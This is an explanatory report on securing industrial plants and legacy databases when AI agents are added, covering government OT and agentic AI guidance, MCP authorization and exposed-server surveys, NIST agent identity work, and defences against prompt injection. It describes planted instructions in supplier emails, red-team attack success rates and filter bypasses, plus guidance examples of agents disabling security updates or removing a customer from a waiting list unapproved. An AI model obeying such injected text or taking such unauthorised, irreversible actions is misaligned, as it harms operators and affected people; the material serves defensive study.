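### Why a five-minute loop tolerates delay

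Five minutes is 100,000 times the 3 ms limit for protection messages in a substation. In the Trane trial, the AI had one minute to reach each decision and used it to compare about 100,000 combinations of settings. If a round trip to the cloud takes 200 ms, it uses about 0.3 per cent of that minute. The owner could sign and encrypt everything on that link without noticing the delay.

Large cooling systems change temperature slowly, and their local controllers can keep pumps and chillers close to their setpoints between updates or if the connection fails. These systems can therefore tolerate delays that a protection relay cannot.

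Leaving the fast decisions to the old equipment avoids the latency problem, but that equipment keeps its weaknesses. If the local controllers accept Modbus commands from any sender, an intruder on the plant's network can bypass the AI and its limits and command the pumps directly.

### Where AI sits in a plant

Engineers often describe a plant with the Purdue model, which arranges the plant's computers in levels from the machinery up to the company's offices. The examples below come from CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine agencies from seven countries published together.

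| Purdue level | What it contains | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and other field devices | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small models that detect unusual readings |
| 2 | Control-room systems for one process | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3 | Systems that supervise the whole site | Predicting maintenance needs, advising operators |
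| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows, analysis of plant data |

According to the agencies, predictive models are typically found at levels 0 to 3 and language models mostly at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. The level is only a rough guide to the danger, and what the AI's output can affect is a more useful one. Google's AI, for example, runs in the cloud, outside the plant, but changes settings on machinery.

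The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025) reports that Pacific Gas and Electric installed a language-model tool at its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California to help workers search technical documents. The tool runs on eight powerful processors at the plant. Its output goes only to people, so it cannot control equipment such as valves, though a wrong answer could still mislead a technician.

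TotalEnergies is testing an assistant from Honeywell in the control room of its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. Thomas Klein, a process control specialist at the refinery, said he was new to working with large language models, according to Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026). BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* reports that the assistant forecast five potential events an average of 12 minutes before the alarm. Operators decide how to respond to each warning. Five correct forecasts are encouraging, but they don't show how many false warnings operators would have to deal with.

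Yokogawa (2025), which supplied the system, announced that several AI agents were directly controlling the removal of acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, connected them to its own control system so that the plant's existing safety functions still applied, and extended their control in three phases. It reported early results of 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gases), about 5 per cent less electricity and far fewer manual interventions. A detailed evaluation was still under way.

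The Fadhili agents use reinforcement learning and are not language models, so a sentence in a document cannot mislead them as it could the agent that orders parts for the waterworks. False sensor readings could still mislead them. Yokogawa supplied both the agents and the control system, which probably made them easier to connect and will make either one harder to replace.

AI can also enter a plant through the software that engineers use to program controllers. Manufacturing Digital's *How Siemens Deployed One of the First Industrial AI Agents* (2026) describes Eigen, a Siemens agent that plans, carries out and checks automation engineering tasks. Switching such an agent off does not remove any unnoticed mistakes it has made in a controller's program.

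### The December 2025 guidance on AI in OT

The nine agencies' advice is voluntary. They warned that AI may be too slow to meet the strict timing requirements of some plants, especially where it helps control equipment. They advised owners to "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop", citing safety and latency.

A human in the loop only adds to the delay. In practice, this advice keeps AI out of fast control and permits it in slow processes where someone has time to step in. The agencies still left room for AI that actively changes control logic, and suggested safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state as points where a person would intervene. Google's operators, who supervise the cooling without approving every change, could probably satisfy that version of the advice. The agencies were firmer about language models,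 which they said "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

They warned that many plants rely on older equipment without standardised data formats or enough computing power, which makes it harder to connect AI and analyse the data. The Trane trial supports this. Its researchers ended up using 50 of the 176 available measurements, even though the buildings were modern enough to have central control systems. Operators of a plant with thirty-year-old controllers from six makers can expect to spend longer on the data than on the AI.

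Some OT devices now come with AI built in, and this AI may need an Internet connection. A plant that replaces a broken controller may therefore acquire AI and an Internet connection without anyone having decided to add them. CISA and its partners want owners to negotiate contracts in which the vendor explains the AI features, lists the software components and says where the models run. The vendor should also tell customers when it finds signs that the AI can give bad advice or take inappropriate actions.

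They also suggested asking whether the product can run on site or without constant access to the Internet or the vendor's cloud. The contract should state when AI features can be turned off, and the operator should be able to turn them off itself. These are reasonable demands, but a small water company may have trouble getting a large manufacturer to accept them.

### Sending data out instead of letting AI in

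The agencies preferred that the plant push data out to the AI rather than give the AI lasting access to the plant. In this design, a computer inside the plant sends readings at intervals to a server outside, where the AI analyses them. Ideally the link carries data only outward, so someone who breaks into the server cannot use the link to reach the plant's controllers.

The example in the guidance is a fictional AI system that predicts the failure of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The prediction goes to the people who schedule maintenance, so an intruder who controlled the AI could make them replace a good part or miss a worn one, but could not stop the generator. The plant's data still needs protection outside the plant, because pressures, flows and network diagrams can help someone plan an attack.

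A one-way link cannot support a system like Google's, in which a cloud service collects readings and sends settings back. An owner who wants this kind of control has to allow an inbound connection to the plant or run the model on site. Running it on site requires hardware and people who can maintain it, and the vendor can no longer update the model at will, which some owners would consider an advantage.

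A plant could also let its own computer fetch a short list of recommended setpoints every five minutes and reject any outside fixed limits. Outsiders could still send bad setpoints within the limits, but they could not send programs or open a connection. This is probably a good compromise for slow processes, and the owner can add it without changing the controllers.

### The May 2026 guidance on AI agents

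Five months later, six agencies from five countries published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It mainly covers agents based on language models and divides their risks into five groups.

| Group | An example from the guidance |
|---|---|
| Privilege | A purchasing agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts, and an intruder who takes over one of its minor tools gains all of it |
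| Design and configuration | A system checks an agent's permissions only at start-up, so the agent can keep using access it should have lost |
| Behaviour | An agent with the goal of keeping a system running turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structure | One agent makes up a result, and other agents accept it and act on it |
| Accountability | Several agents process a payment, and nobody can tell which of them caused an error |

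The agencies advised giving each agent its own identity and only the access its task requires, with credentials that expire when the job is done. The system should recheck permission at every request, and an agent should never be able to change its own privileges. An agent that orders pump parts could then read fault reports and place orders but not alter a supplier's bank details.

Old software often makes it difficult to restrict an AI agent's access, for example when the only account available to the agent is a clerk's. The owner can put a gateway between the agent and the old system to pass on a few permitted requests and block the rest. The agent never receives the clerk's password, but the gateway needs it, so the owner has to protect the gateway well.

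The agencies also told organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to extend their access and independence gradually. They suggested considering other solutions first, including dropping a repetitive task of little value.

It can be hard to tell in advance whether a task is low-risk. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to do what its user wanted. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not undo it. Similarly, an agent ordering spare parts could cancel the order for a safety valve to stay within budget. Owners should therefore assess each action an agent can take as well as the task as a whole. The agencies similarly recommended classifying actions by their likely impact and by whether someone can reverse them.

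By this standard, nobody should give a language-model agent the job that Aramco gave its agents at Fadhili. The stricter rule for language models makes sense. Engineers can fairly easily confine an agent that outputs a dozen numbers by setting a range for each one, but nobody can list all the ways an agent could do harm if it reads documents, writes emails and calls other programs.

### What an owner can still change once an agent is running

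The agencies grouped their measures by stage, from design to daily operation, and addressed many of the early-stage measures to developers and vendors. An owner who already has an agent in service is mostly limited to changing what surrounds it.

Limits in the system that receives the AI's output are the easiest safeguards to add. Without the vendor's help, the waterworks can program its purchasing gateway to reject any order above $500 or from an unknown supplier. The limits stay in force when the vendor changes the model. Google's local control system applies limits to cooling commands in the same way. Choosing the limits is the hard part, as the managers in the Trane trial found.

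An owner can also reduce an agent's permissions later, but by then other people and programs may depend on them. In the agencies' purchasing example, other agents relied on the purchasing agent's output, so removing its access to contracts could stop work in departments that didn't know it existed. The owner should first record which permissions the agent uses for a few weeks, then remove the unused ones. This should disrupt little, though the owner could remove a permission that someone needs only once a year.

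At least some logging can also be added after the agent is deployed. The owner can log every request that reaches its own systems, but it can log the agent's intermediate steps only if the vendor makes them available. Without those steps, it may be impossible to find out why the agent placed a strange order.

Owners can best settle the remaining questions in the purchase contract. If a product works only with the vendor's cloud, the owner cannot make it work offline afterwards. The owner can block its Internet connection, but may lose ordinary functions along with the AI. The owner also cannot use a switch that the vendor never built, or count on notice of faults that the vendor never promised to give. An owner who missed these terms can ask for them when the contract is renewed, and will have more leverage if it could realistically buy from someone else.

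Even a good switch is useful only if the plant can run without the AI. The December guidance calls for a way back to conventional automation or manual control, and the agencies warned that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. The Trane trial avoided this problem by accident, because the old controls ran the buildings every other day. A plant could run on its old controls one day a month to confirm that the fallback works. If the AI saves 9 per cent of the energy, this would reduce the saving by only about 0.3 percentage points.

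### Whether human approval is real protection

Both sets of guidance rely heavily on human approval, but Google dropped it for routine changes because its operators found it too much work. The volume of changes may be why. In the Trane trial, the AI produced a set of up to 12 settings every five minutes, or 288 sets a day. An operator who spent one minute on each set would need 4.8 hours a day, and a minute is little time to judge 12 settings that affect one another.

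If one set in a thousand is harmful, the operators would see a harmful one about every three and a half days, after approving roughly a thousand good ones. Few people could stay alert under those conditions, and most would probably start to approve everything. Requiring approval might then be worse than not requiring it, because managers would believe that someone was checking.

Operators also need information that the AI did not have. If a false reading misled the AI, its proposal will seem reasonable to an operator who looks at the same reading. CISA and its partners recommended training staff to check AI output against other sensors or with their own senses, such as by listening to a pump. These checks take time, so operators can do them for only a few decisions.

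The May guidance reserves human approval for actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse. The system's designers or operators decide which actions those are, never the agent. If three proposals a day need approval, an operator can spend ten minutes on each and use only half an hour in total. The plant must also be able to tolerate the delay. If nobody responds, the old automatic controls should keep running, since stopping a cooling system or a chemical process can itself be dangerous.

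Operator approval is least reliable in an emergency, when alarms are sounding and operators have the least time. An agent is also likely to propose unusual actions then, because conditions are unlike those it was trained on. The agencies recognised part of this problem when they warned that false alarms from AI can distract operators and cause further mistakes, and that problems can escalate before anyone notices. The plant needs fixed limits and an automatic return to the old controls in an emergency, because these work just as well when operators are busy.

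An owner can measure how much protection operator approval gives. During simulator training, supervisors can mix harmful proposals with normal ones, in both busy and quiet shifts, and count how many the operators reject. If they reject nine out of ten harmful proposals, approval is a useful safeguard. If they reject only two, the owner should reduce the number of proposals or restrict what the AI may do, rather than rely on the operators to catch its mistakes.

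## Authorization added to the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives AI agents a standard way to reach tools and data, including old systems whose designers never planned for agents. Anthropic released it in November 2024 without requiring a login. In March 2025 its maintainers added rules for authorization, the decision about what a caller may do. They have revised those rules three times since, but servers still do not have to follow them. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) reported that 40.55 per cent of the 7,973 servers found on the Internet let anyone use their tools.

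### One request from an agent to an old database

Without a common protocol, developers have to write a separate connection for each pair of agent and system, so five agents and twenty systems could need 100 connections. With MCP, each agent needs one client and each system needs one server, for a total of 25 pieces of software.

An MCP server is a program that sits in front of a system and offers a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a list of inputs. The server is a kind of gateway, although developers usually build it to allow a connection rather than to protect anything.

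Suppose an engineer at the waterworks asks the agent which pumps have failed twice this year. The client requests the server's list of tools. The AI model reads their descriptions, picks a tool that searches fault reports and fills in the dates, and the client sends this request to the server. The server translates it into a query that the 1990s maintenance database accepts, logs in to the database with a username and password from its own settings, and runs the query. The server returns the results to the client, which adds them to the text the model reads, and the model answers that pumps 4 and 11 have failed twice.

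A system can check who is making a request both when the request reaches the server and when the server logs in to the database. MCP's authorization rules cover only the first check. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* notes that a real chain can be longer, with several clients, servers and login services belonging to different organisations.

### From no login to OAuth

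MCP's designers first had in mind one application and one server on the same computer, according to Jaiswal's *MCP 2026-07-28* (2026). AWS's *Open Protocols for Agent Interoperability Part 2* describes how users downloaded servers and ran them on their own machines. A login would have added little because the server already ran with its user's permissions and nobody else could reach it over the network. A login becomes more useful when someone puts the same server on the Internet so that colleagues can use it too.

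The framework that Model Context Protocol (2025) announced in March is based on OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes the current steps. When the client sends a request without authorization, the MCP server refuses it and returns information that the client uses to find an authorization server, the service that handles logins. The client opens a browser window, where the engineer logs in and approves certain permissions. The authorization server issues an access token, a string of characters that the client must attach to every later request. The MCP server checks that the token is valid and covers the requested action.

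| Version | What it added for authorization | What existing servers had to change |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No required authentication | Nothing, as this was the first version |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth | Remote servers had to move to a new way of carrying messages, but could stay open |
| June 2025 | Tokens that work at only one server | Servers using OAuth had to publish where clients can get tokens, and reject tokens meant for other servers |
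| November 2025 | Permission in steps, and a preferred new way for clients to register | Little, because the older registration method still worked |
| July 2026 | Stricter checks on which service issued a login response or credential | Every server adopting the version had to drop sessions and the opening handshake, whether or not it used OAuth |

Authorization stayed optional throughout, including in the July release, although SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) had reported beforehand that the new version "mandates OAuth 2.1". Under the published text, local servers should take their credentials from the computer they run on instead of using OAuth.

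The June 2025 change fixed a problem with using many servers at once. Suppose the engineer's agent also uses a travel company's MCP server. If a token worked on any server, a dishonest travel company could use the one it received to read the waterworks' fault reports. Model Context Protocol (2025) therefore required clients to name the server they want a token for.

In July 2026, the maintainers removed the need for a server to remember earlier messages so that large services could send each request to any available machine. The Agentic AI Foundation expected most servers that only look things up to need modest updates, and those that rely on sessions or long-running work to need a wider review. Most of the July work had little to do with logins, but one change helps with retrofits. *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) explains that each remote request now carries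 the tool's name in a header, which a gateway can read without opening the rest of the message. The waterworks could therefore block a tool that deletes records by adding one rule at the gateway.

The maintainers also deprecated the older registration method, which let any client register itself automatically with a login service. Zhou and colleagues had found this method on 1,118 of 2,428 servers with OAuth (46 per cent). Deprecated features stay in the protocol for at least twelve months, so the maintainers cannot remove this one before July 2027. This gives owners time to change, but attackers can still use the old method until owners turn it off, just as they can send unsigned readings to the display that accepts both signed and unsigned ones.

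New versions have spread unevenly. In January, Stack Overflow (2026) described the June 2025 version as more widely implemented than the November one. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* found in April 2026 that 89.4 per cent of the services it reached reported the March 2025 version. That figure probably exaggerates the delay. Censys mistook the March version for the latest, and servers of that period normally reply with the version the caller requests if they support it, so the result may partly reflect the version the scanner requested.

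The next version of the protocol is due on 30 March 2027, and Delimarsky and Soria Parra plan two a year after that (*A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, 2026). The owner of an old database can keep up by updating the MCP server without changing the database.

### Why the old database sees one account

MCP forbids a server from passing on the tokens it receives, for the same reason that it ties each token to one server. The database at the waterworks therefore never receives the engineer's token, and the server needs its own database login. The simplest choice is one account for all users.

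Suppose 40 employees use the agent. Thirty-eight are allowed only to read records, and two may also change suppliers' bank details. The shared account must be able to do both, so the database will accept a change of bank details on behalf of any of the 40. Only the MCP server's code can block unauthorized changes. The database log can't show which employee made a change, because every entry lists the same account.

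The server may not reliably keep its callers separate. Huang and colleagues, cited by Zhou and colleagues, found that MCP servers commonly reused a saved authorization for later tool calls regardless of who was calling. A clerk's agent could then use the authorization from a manager's earlier login.

Ordinary web applications have used shared database accounts for decades, and mostly these work well enough. But a web application gives its users a fixed set of forms, and its developers can test what each one does. An agent can combine tools in ways nobody tested, and one employee may run several agents at once. The system's owner therefore has more reason to want a second check inside the database and a log that shows which agent did what.

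Full per-agent identity would require the database to recognise each agent and the person behind it, hold separate permissions for them and record both names with every action. If each of the 40 employees had three agents, someone would have to create 120 accounts, review their permissions and delete them when people left. An old system may not have room for that many accounts, or its maker may charge for each one. Few databases from the 1990s can read an OAuth token, so the owner could not simply send the identity with the query.

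A cheaper arrangement would give the waterworks most of the benefit. The owner creates two database accounts, one that can only read and one that can also change bank details. The MCP server checks the employee's token and uses the second account only for the two authorised people. If the server properly separates the two logins, a mistake in one tool's permission check no longer lets the other 38 employees change anything. The server records the person, the agent and the time of each request, and the owner can match these records with the database log. None of this requires new database software. But an intruder who took over the server would still have both passwords.

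### Agents that work when nobody is there

Checking a token adds no noticeable delay when an agent looks up fault reports, but a person may take hours to approve a new permission in OAuth's browser window. If the waterworks' agent needs a new permission at 2 a.m. to order a part, it has to wait until someone arrives. A login service can issue a refresh token, which renews an expired access token without a new login, but this does not grant permissions that nobody has approved.

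Owners can avoid the overnight wait for approval by granting broad permissions in advance or pasting a permanent key into the agent's settings. Either choice makes the agent more useful at night but also makes a stolen credential more dangerous. It is safer to pre-approve only orders within the limits already set in the purchasing gateway and leave the rest until morning.

Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *The New MCP Roadmap*, acknowledged in August that MCP authorization assumes a person approving access in a browser, while callers are increasingly cloud agents whose users are absent. They made agent identity a priority. They want servers to recognise such agents in a standard way, and agents to be able to give other agents narrower permissions. They also want clients to prove they hold a cryptographic key when using a token, so that a thief who copies only the token cannot use it.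 These changes would give the MCP server much better information about its callers, but the database would benefit only if the owner also replaced the shared account.

### How many servers have no login

Surveys of open servers differ in what they count. *It's 2 AM*, by the security company Bitsight, counted only servers that lacked any authorization, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the result. Censys listed the tools that servers advertised but did not use them. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that each server responded as an MCP server should, then recorded what kind of login it required. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested how servers behaved but reported only whether they had OAuth. The newest figure comes from Aleinikov (2026), *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)*, a post on an engineer's personal blog that relies on data from AllMCPs.

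| Survey | Date | Servers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiliconANGLE, on Bitsight's survey | December 2025 | Not given | About 1,000 with no authorization |
| Censys | April 2026 | 12,520 | No share given |
| Zhou and colleagues | May 2026 | 7,973 | 40.55% with no authentication, 29% with fixed keys, 30.45% with OAuth |
| Padilla | July 2026 | 414 | 91.8% without OAuth |
| Aleinikov | December 2026 | 8,774 | 53% with no authentication |

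Padilla's 91.8 per cent counts all servers without OAuth, including those that block unauthorized users by requiring a fixed key. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55 per cent, which combines open servers with those that use fixed keys. The remaining gap probably comes from differences in how the researchers assembled their samples. For the same reason, the rise from 40.55 per cent in May to 53 per cent in December does not show that security got worse.

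Zhou and colleagues provide the best estimate, because they distinguished the kinds of login and checked their own method. Two researchers reviewed 100 of the servers by hand and found that all but one were real MCP servers. In a random sample of the open servers, most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, but one was a company's internal customer database with more than 5,000 records, which its owner had left open by mistake. The team reported it. Some open servers, such as those that offer only public weather data, need no login. Nobody has measured the share of servers that are dangerously open, but it must therefore be well below 40 per cent.

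Many of these servers also seem to be short-lived. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one round of measurement, 41.6 per cent did not appear in a second scan three days later. Padilla took this as evidence that developers put servers online quickly and without a security review, but the second scan may also have missed some. If servers kept disappearing at that rate, fewer than one in a hundred would last a month, which is hard to believe of servers that companies use for daily work.

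Censys counted 12,520 MCP services on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 on 6 May. Much of the increase probably came from its scanner finding servers that already existed, because it had begun collecting the data only on 24 April.

Security scores that automated tools assign to MCP servers are even less reliable. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) describes a July study in which existing scanners rated 96.89 per cent of servers as risky, a signal the researchers judged unreliable. Because the scanners flagged nearly every server, their ratings do not help an owner decide which one to fix.

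These surveys all miss servers on private networks, so owners will have to count the open ones themselves. Servers on private networks are the most likely to sit in front of a hospital's or a plant's old database. An open server there is safe from strangers on the Internet, but not from an intruder already inside the network.

### Whether the login should have come first

Starting without a login was more defensible than the survey figures suggest. In November 2024 a mandatory login would have protected very little, because most servers ran on their users' own machines. It would also have slowed developers down. Soria Parra and Delimarsky wrote that implementers spend most of their integration time on authorization. Developers might have passed over a more demanding protocol for a simpler one whose designers never added security.

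Few protocols become as common as MCP so quickly. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits, four times as many as at the start of the year. This is not a count of users, because automated systems download the same kit repeatedly.

Early security rules might also have been wrong. The maintainers recommended automatic client registration in March 2025 and deprecated it sixteen months later, after seeing how people used it. They could hardly have learned how people would use it before anyone had adopted the protocol.

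Zhou and colleagues argued that many developers built only enough of the login process for client and server to work together, and left out important checks. All 119 OAuth servers they tested had at least one flaw. These servers may be less secure than average, because the team included only those it could test from start to finish, all of which allowed automatic registration. Adding security late is also only part of the explanation. An earlier study cited by Zhou and colleagues found that 97 of 100 ordinary OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed, even though OAuth had been in use for years by then.

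The maintainers' most damaging decision was probably not requiring a login for remote servers in March 2025. By then they had a design for authorization, and they were replacing the way remote servers carry messages, so developers had to change those servers anyway. The requirement could have exempted local servers. A written rule would not have forced anyone to comply, but the software kits could have refused to start a remote server without a login unless the developer deliberately turned the check off. Someone offering public weather data would have needed one extra line of code to do so, and a company exposing its customer database without a login might have noticed the mistake.

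The kits could still do this for new servers. For existing ones, popular AI applications could warn users before connecting to an open server, much as Chrome labelled unencrypted websites. MCP has several of the advantages that helped the web: a few widely used kits and applications, and software that is easy to update. It also had a first authorization framework within five months, while a secure version of Modbus took 39 years. Adding logins to MCP servers should therefore go much faster than adding signatures to controllers, but the owner of an old database with one shared account will still have to fix that separately.

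### NIST's work on agent identity

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems from products already on sale. From February to 2 April 2026, NIST invited comments on how agents differ from other software, the standards that organisations already use, and how to identify agents, limit their access and audit their actions (NIST, 2026).

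The project would adapt existing standards, including OAuth, according to Biometric Update. It would also examine logs that trace each action to an agent, and then to the person who gave the agent its permissions. If an agent at the waterworks changed a supplier's bank details, such a log would show which agent did it and which of the two authorised employees had allowed it to.

Adapting existing standards is sensible because companies already own software that supports them, and MCP uses them too. However, the standards work only where both sides can read a token. The centre could help owners of old systems most by including a database with a single shared account in one of its examples and showing how much an MCP server or gateway can do in place of the database.

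NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also planned listening sessions with people who deploy agents, to hear about the technical, operational and regulatory obstacles they face, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The sessions were for financial services, health care and education, so there was none for water and energy companies, which have some of the oldest equipment.

More detailed publications followed, starting in August with *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), which opened a series on agent identity by arguing that agents need a strong identity foundation. NIST (2026) then finalised guidelines on keeping access tokens away from attackers, which matter for any MCP server that uses OAuth because an ordinary access token works for whoever holds it. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) covered how to design the systems that manage agents'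 identities.

Private companies do not have to follow NIST's guidance, but they can use it when buying software. A hospital choosing an MCP server for its records system could ask the supplier whether the server logs the person and the agent behind each request, whether it can use several database accounts, and how quickly the hospital can cancel one agent's access without stopping the others.

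## Protecting existing agents from prompt injection

A login identifies the agent that sends a request, but not the person whose instructions the agent is following. Suppose a waterworks' maintenance agent has a valid access token and permission to book pump shutdowns. If the agent follows an instruction planted in a supplier's email and books a shutdown of the wrong pump, the scheduling system still receives an authorised request.

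Prompt injection has no known complete fix. An owner can switch to a model trained to resist planted instructions, put a filter in front of the model, or rebuild the software around the model so that outside text cannot determine which actions the agent takes. Switching models changes the running system least, and rebuilding changes it most. Only rebuilding gives a firm guarantee, which covers the actions the agent can take but not whether every detail of them is correct.

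### Why the flaw resists patching

A language model reads the developer's instructions, the engineer's request and the supplier's email as a single stream of text, and it predicts each word or part of a word from everything before it. Developers can mark the email as data, but the marks are also text, and nothing guarantees that the model will follow them.

The UK National Cyber Security Centre's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, a flaw that websites have had for nearly 30 years. A website might ask for a visitor's name and paste the answer into a command in SQL, the language of many databases. If the visitor types SQL instead of a name, the database may run it.

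Programmers can fix SQL injection properly with parameterised queries. The website gives the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the missing value, such as a customer's name, separately. The database never runs the name as a command, whatever it contains, because a database engine already handles commands and values differently. David C wrote that in a language model "there is only ever 'next token'", so there may never be an equivalent fix. OpenAI acknowledged the same month that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*.

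The history of SQL injection is discouraging, even though the flaw had a good fix. Attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on databases and few had dealt with the flaw. It took a decade of break-ins and leaks before safer defaults made the attacks rare. Companies are now connecting agents to their systems in much the same way, but prompt injection has no comparable fix that they could install later.

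David C advised organisations to assume someone will sometimes mislead the model, and to limit what it can do when that happens. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

### The email about pump 4

Suppose an engineer asks the agent to read the pump supplier's latest email and book a shutdown of pump 4 at the time proposed in it. An ordinary agent fetches the email and adds it to the model's input. The model uses that input, including the supplier's words, to choose the next action, and the agent sends a booking to a scheduling system from the 1990s. Each defence acts at a different point in this process.

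| Step | Further training | Filter | Redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the email | No change | The filter removes text that looks like a planted instruction | A model without tools reads the email |
| The agent chooses its next action | The model is less likely to obey the email | No protection against text that the filter missed | A program fixed the possible actions before anyone opened the email |
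| The agent sends the booking | No check | No check | A policy checks the pump, the time and where each came from |

Neither training nor a filter helps if the email simply gives a bad date, because the agent is looking for a date. The redesign helps only if someone has written a rule that rejects that date.

### Further training of the model

Training the model to resist prompt injection requires the fewest changes at the waterworks. The agent's tools, accounts and connection to the scheduling system can stay as they are, and the owner only has to switch to a newer model and test the agent again. But the model's developer does the training, so an owner who uses a commercial model has to wait for the developer to do it.

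The best models now resist most known attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) gives results from the security company Gray Swan, which tested models in 37 scenarios with 1,804 attacks, selected because they worked against many models. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1 per cent of cases with one attempt and 1.0 per cent with 15. With 15 attempts, they succeeded in 9.2 per cent of cases against the best model from another developer, and in 24 to 53 per cent against most of the others. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that 2.94 to 3.77 per cent of attacks hidden in emails, files and similar material succeeded in OpenAI's own tests of its GPT-5.6 models. Gray Swan and OpenAI used different attacks, so their figures are not comparable.

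A success rate of 0.1 per cent is low for a single email, but an attacker can send many. If every attempt were independent and as effective as those in the test, someone who sent 1,000 different emails would have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. The waterworks might notice so many strange emails, but the sender would risk little by trying.

Attackers can succeed much more often when they practise on their target. Gray Swan trained an attacking program on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Against Fable 5.1, 56.87 per cent of those attempts succeeded. As Anthropic noted, this test is harsher than most real conditions because a real attacker rarely knows the system so well or gets so many tries.

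All of those successful attacks were against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's software uses to answer some requests that look related to hacking. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. An owner who keeps an old model as a backup, or uses a cheap one for part of the work, may therefore get much less protection than the main model's score suggests.

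Published scores also go out of date. The Decoder reported that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0 per cent of cases on Gray Swan's test. In the September document, the figure for the same model was 4.8 per cent, after nine scenarios and 670 attacks were added. Changes in how Gray Swan ran the test may explain part of the rise.

Owners who run an openly available model on their own computers have more choice, because they can install a version trained to resist prompt injection. *AttriGuard* (2026) compared several such versions. One version of Llama 3.3 reduced the success rate of one kind of attack from 22.1 to 0.8 per cent. It also completed 78 per cent of ordinary tasks instead of 60, mainly because the training happened to correct badly formatted tool requests. On a smaller Llama model, two other training methods stopped the attacks but cut completed tasks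 from 35 per cent to 24 and 18 per cent. After installing such a version, the owner therefore has to retest the agent's ordinary work as well as its security, just as the maker of the bleed detector does after retraining against altered scans.

### A filter in front of the model

The owner can add a filter without changing the model or the scheduling system. The filter checks everything the agent's tools return, including emails, and blocks or removes suspicious text before the model reads it. Some filters are small programs trained to recognise attacks, and others use a second language model to rewrite the text.

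Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a filter that rewrites text. With GPT-4o, it cut the attack success rate from 57.7 per cent to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 83 to 74 per cent. The researchers took the zero partly as a sign that the attacks in existing tests were too weak. In published tests, attacks have defeated many filters, including some that had stopped every attack in earlier trials.

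Filters also make mistakes with legitimate text. In the *AttriGuard* comparison, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 58 per cent of ordinary tasks without a filter, but only 33 to 40 per cent with any of three small filters. Maintenance correspondence may be especially difficult because it is full of genuine instructions. For example, a filter might delete a supplier's safety instruction to close a valve before the technician arrives.

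A filter is still a useful extra layer, especially for an agent whose model the owner cannot change yet. In the coding test with the trained attacker, Anthropic's filters cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 56.87 to 12.80 per cent, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. David C advised distrusting any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the email

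CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) comes closer to a parameterised query. It fixes the list of possible actions before reading the email, which can then supply only the values those actions use. The design builds on the programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to keep untrusted text away from the model that can act and have a second model, which cannot act, read it instead.

The planning model receives the engineer's request and a description of the available tools. It does not receive the email. From the request alone, it writes a short computer program, which for pump 4 would have these steps:

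1. Fetch the latest email from the supplier's address.
2. Have the reading model extract a start time and a duration.
3. Ask the scheduling system whether pump 4 can stop at that time.
4. If it can, book the shutdown. If not, inform the engineer.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, then runs the program. At step 2 it gives the email to the reading model, which has no tools and can only return a time and a duration in the required format. An instruction in the email to stop pump 11 may mislead the reading model, but the model can only return a wrong time or duration. The program has no step that stops pump 11, and the planning model never receives the email or the two values taken from it.

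The interpreter also records where every value came from. The pump number came from the engineer, while the start time and duration came from the email. If the program adds the two to work out when the shutdown ends, the result also counts as coming from the email.

Before each action, the interpreter runs a policy, a small piece of code that allows or blocks the action. The policy for bookings could require that the pump number came from the engineer, that the shutdown falls within working hours and lasts at most six hours, and that no other pump at the station is out of service.

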